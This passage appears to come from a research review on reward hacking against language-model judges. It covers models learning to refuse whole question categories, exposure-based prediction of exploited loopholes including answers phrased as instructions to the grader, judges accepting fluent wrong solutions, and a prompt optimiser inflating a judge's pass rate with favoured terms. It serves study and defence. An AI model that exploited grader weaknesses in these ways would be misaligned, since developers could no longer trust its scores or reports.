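Only 17 of the 750 training questions asked about a former state, and Llama answered 12 of those correctly. To test whether these answers were the cause, Yue and Vance copied another strict judge's rejections and changed only the verdicts on those 12. Llama refused questions about 31% of the unseen capitals when all 12 answers were accepted, 85% when four were rejected and 97% when all 12 were rejected. In a similar test with a more lenient judge, the refusal rate rose from 5% with none rejected to 90% with all 12.

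The reward scheme may explain why four rejections had such a large effect. A model gets a higher reward for answering than for saying "I don't know" only if the judge accepts more than half of its answers. If the judge also rejected Llama's answers to the other five questions, the four extra rejections meant that it accepted only 8 of 17, or 47%. A model that can't predict which answers the judge will accept then gets a higher reward by refusing the whole category. This would also explain why the students refused most of the capitals that their own judge would have accepted.

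The models could still answer the questions about capitals. When Yue and Vance prevented Llama from replying "I don't know", it correctly answered 94% of those it had refused. The problem didn't show up in the usual totals, because students trained with strict judges refused 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for students trained with random rejections. But the refusals of the students trained with strict judges were concentrated in particular categories.

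Combining the verdicts of five judges didn't help. The majority rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 right answers, and the students refused 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they had known. The judges mostly made the same mistakes. When one judge rejected a right answer, at least two of three others also rejected it 76 to 88% of the time.

Training worked better with a reward that used no judge. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained model, then rewarded the most common answer if at least 20 samples gave it, and "I don't know" otherwise. The resulting models refused only 9% and 11% of the questions about capitals and scored almost as well overall as those trained with the answer key. The method did worse in one of the six combinations of model and dataset, where the model's samples often had the same wrong answer.

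These results are for short factual answers from fairly small models. Yue and Vance made one attempt on a task about refusing requests, but they couldn't tell whether the effect extends to such tasks because the judges' rejections didn't concentrate on particular categories.

### Predicting which weakness training will find

A judge may have many weaknesses, but training can reinforce only those that the model happens to trigger. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured this before training as

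exposure = N × p × a,

where N is the number of answers per training step, p the share of answers that show a given pattern, and a the share of those that the judge wrongly accepts. With 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of answers and passes 61% of the time earns about 3.1 rewards per step. One that appears in 0.5% and passes 90% of the time earns about 1.2. The more common pattern should take over first, even though the judge is better at rejecting it.

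Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on maths problems using seven judges that compared its answers with the correct ones. They tracked 14 kinds of empty answer, such as bare symbols, unsupported claims to be correct and text phrased as instructions to the grader. The untrained model almost never produced these (19 times in 174,760 answers), so they first fine-tuned it on data that included examples at different rates.

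A pattern took over in 12 of 33 runs with added examples. In all 12, it was the pattern with the highest exposure. It was the pattern that the judge accepted most often in only 6 of them, and the one that the model produced most often in 2. Lyu and colleagues recorded predictions for ten further runs before training, and nine were right.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. In a group of eight answers, an accepted one has an advantage of

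√(7(1 − q) / (8q)),

where q is the share of the group that the judge accepts. That is about 2.5 if only one answer passes and 0.5 if six do. On a hard problem, an empty answer may be the only one that passes, so it has a large effect on training.

A more accurate judge was not necessarily safer. Before the training runs, a judge fine-tuned to check maths was 97.9% accurate and its base model was 93.3% accurate. But the fine-tuned judge accepted more of the empty answers, and on hard problems the model in training exploited it in all three runs, compared with one of three when the base model was the judge.

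Some newer judges accept far fewer of these patterns. Qwen3.6-35B accepted one of the 14 on 85% of problems and almost none of the others, and Qwen3.8-27B accepted no pattern on more than 1.5% of problems. The experiment also covers only known patterns, one small model and artificially raised starting rates. It gives good evidence about which weakness training finds first, but not about how often training would find one without the raised rates.

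### A stronger judge or a wider gap?

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tested the theory that a judge is safe as long as it is much more capable than the model it grades. Wang trained models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school maths problems, using 12 combinations of model and judge. The judges saw each solution but not the correct answer. The table shows results after 150 training steps for the smaller model, which started with 33% accuracy on new problems. Separation is the chance that, before training, the judge scored a random right answer above a random wrong one.

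| Judge | Separation | Answers accepted, before and after | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 47 → 58% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.84 | 57 → 91% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 60 → 88% | 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.83 | 59 → 94% | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.76 | 60 → 91% | 11% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.76 | 62 → 100% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.74 | 68 → 100% | 9% |

Every judge accepted more answers after training, but accuracy didn't rise with any of them. With correct rewards and the same training recipe, accuracy ended at 32%, so the large drops in accuracy came from the judges. The larger model improved by 5.4 points with correct rewards, but didn't detectably improve with any judge.

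Most of the wrong answers that passed were fluent solutions with a faulty set-up or an arithmetic mistake, and none were empty. One was correct in every step except the final sum.

Wang compared the 0.5B model under the 3B judge with the 1.5B model under the 7B judge to separate the effect of the judge's ability from that of the gap in ability between judge and model. The gap was wider in the first pair, so according to the theory, the 3B judge's false-positive rate should have risen no faster than the 7B judge's. But it rose 30% of the way from its starting value to 100% in about 17 steps, while the 7B judge's took 45. A second comparison gave a similar result.

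Across all 12 combinations, judges with better separation ended up accepting fewer wrong answers (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). But 12 combinations were too few to rule out a separate effect of the gap. Only one judge was smaller than the model it graded, and that judge was about as good at the problems as the model, so the study provides little evidence about judges much weaker than the models they grade.

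### A better score for the same work

An optimiser can also take advantage of a judge without training a model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, September 2026) describes systems in which one language model repeatedly rewrites another's prompt and keeps the versions that score best. One system checked contracts against company policy, and a judge decided whether its explanations matched those of human reviewers.

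The optimiser added an instruction to begin every explanation with a fixed passage full of terms the judge favoured. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system got no better at finding problems in contracts. A metamorphic test could have detected the judge's weakness, because adding the same passage to an explanation without changing its substance shouldn't turn a fail into a pass.

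The exact size of the increase is uncertain because the two rates seem to cover different numbers of cases. The test sets in which explanations were scored this way had at most 19 cases, and no single total of 19 or fewer can produce both percentages.

### Does a steadier reward model produce better answers?

Wu and colleagues tested whether their reward model, trained to give paraphrases similar scores, also helps to produce better answers than a standard reward model does. Each reward model chose the best of 64 answers to each prompt, for about 3,000 prompts from each of two collections. The researchers also fine-tuned a language model on the answers each reward model had chosen.

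Llama-3-70B then compared the results and chose those from the steadier reward model more often in every setting, in up to 59% of comparisons. With about 3,000 prompts, chance alone would rarely produce a lead that large. The lead also held when Wu and colleagues controlled more strictly for length. However, Llama-3-70B has biases of its own, and no people checked its verdicts.

The standard reward model had scored higher on the original benchmark, but the steadier one mostly did better on altered text. Anyone choosing by the original scores would have picked the model that gave worse results. This supports testing reward models on altered text, but the comparison covers only two models.

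### How developers check graders

OpenAI found one faulty reward only after it had affected released models. ChatGPT had begun to mention goblins and similar creatures unusually often. The optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* compares answers to the same training tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality was higher for the answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets checked. That percentage shows a consistent direction but not the size of the bonus. The answers may also have differed in other ways, so adding the word to otherwise identical answers would be a cleaner test. A developer could run either test before training if they thought to check for that kind of word.

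According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, a feedback loop in training also spread the habit to other modes, and OpenAI has since removed the reward. Similarly, when Yue and Vance rewarded long answers in a smaller experiment, the models gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. A style can spread more easily than a fact because it fits almost any question.

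Researchers can also test the trained model instead of the grader. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes training a model to believe that its grader prefers a certain coding style, then testing whether the model adopts that style. The model might do so because it thinks users want the style too, so the test gives the user or the developer the opposite preference, and the model can't satisfy both them and the grader. This can show whether a model prioritizes its grader's preferences, but not whether the grader's verdicts are sound.

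Wahi's systems limit what the judge can decide. Fixed rules reject certain prompt changes regardless of the judge's verdict. Each test set also includes a case that no system can pass legitimately, so a perfect score triggers an investigation. In about 50 rounds of optimisation, these and similar checks stopped or reversed 13 changes.

Wahi also compared a code-quality judge with reference scores. The judge matched them exactly on 80% of the 15 examples used to tune it, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. The reference scores may explain some of the drop, since people scored only 15 of the 54 examples and a model scored the rest. Tightening the wording of the judge's rubric over four rounds didn't help, but requiring the judge to give its reasons before the score raised exact agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%.

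There is no common standard for such checks. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that anyone who trains or evaluates with a model judge should vary its prompt and format, try to mislead it, and report how much the results change. Gupta and Joshi found that studies rarely describe their graders in enough detail for others to reproduce the errors. They recommend reporting false positives and false negatives on the trained model's own answers at the start and end of training.

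### Can a stability test predict the harm?

A single reversal rate, measured before training, is unlikely to predict the harm. A 20% rate could come from random errors that mostly slow learning, or from higher scores for a feature that the model can learn to add. To tell which, a tester needs to measure which way the verdicts move when an answer gains a particular feature, and how often the model already produces that feature. Lyu and colleagues' results suggest that these two measurements together can identify the most likely problem.

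A judge can also pass every stability test and still do harm. If it always rejects right answers about former states, changing the layout or repeating the question won't reveal the problem. Yue and Vance recommend giving the judge answers that are known to be right, or that the untrained model gives consistently, and counting the rejections for each kind of question. After training, counting the model's refusals the same way would show whether it had stopped answering one kind of question.

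The test should use answers from the model about to be trained, and developers should repeat it during training. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a judge rejected 68% of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% of those from stronger ones. In some of Lyu and colleagues' runs, a pattern with low exposure at the start later replaced the first one, so a test run only before training would have predicted the first problem but missed the second.
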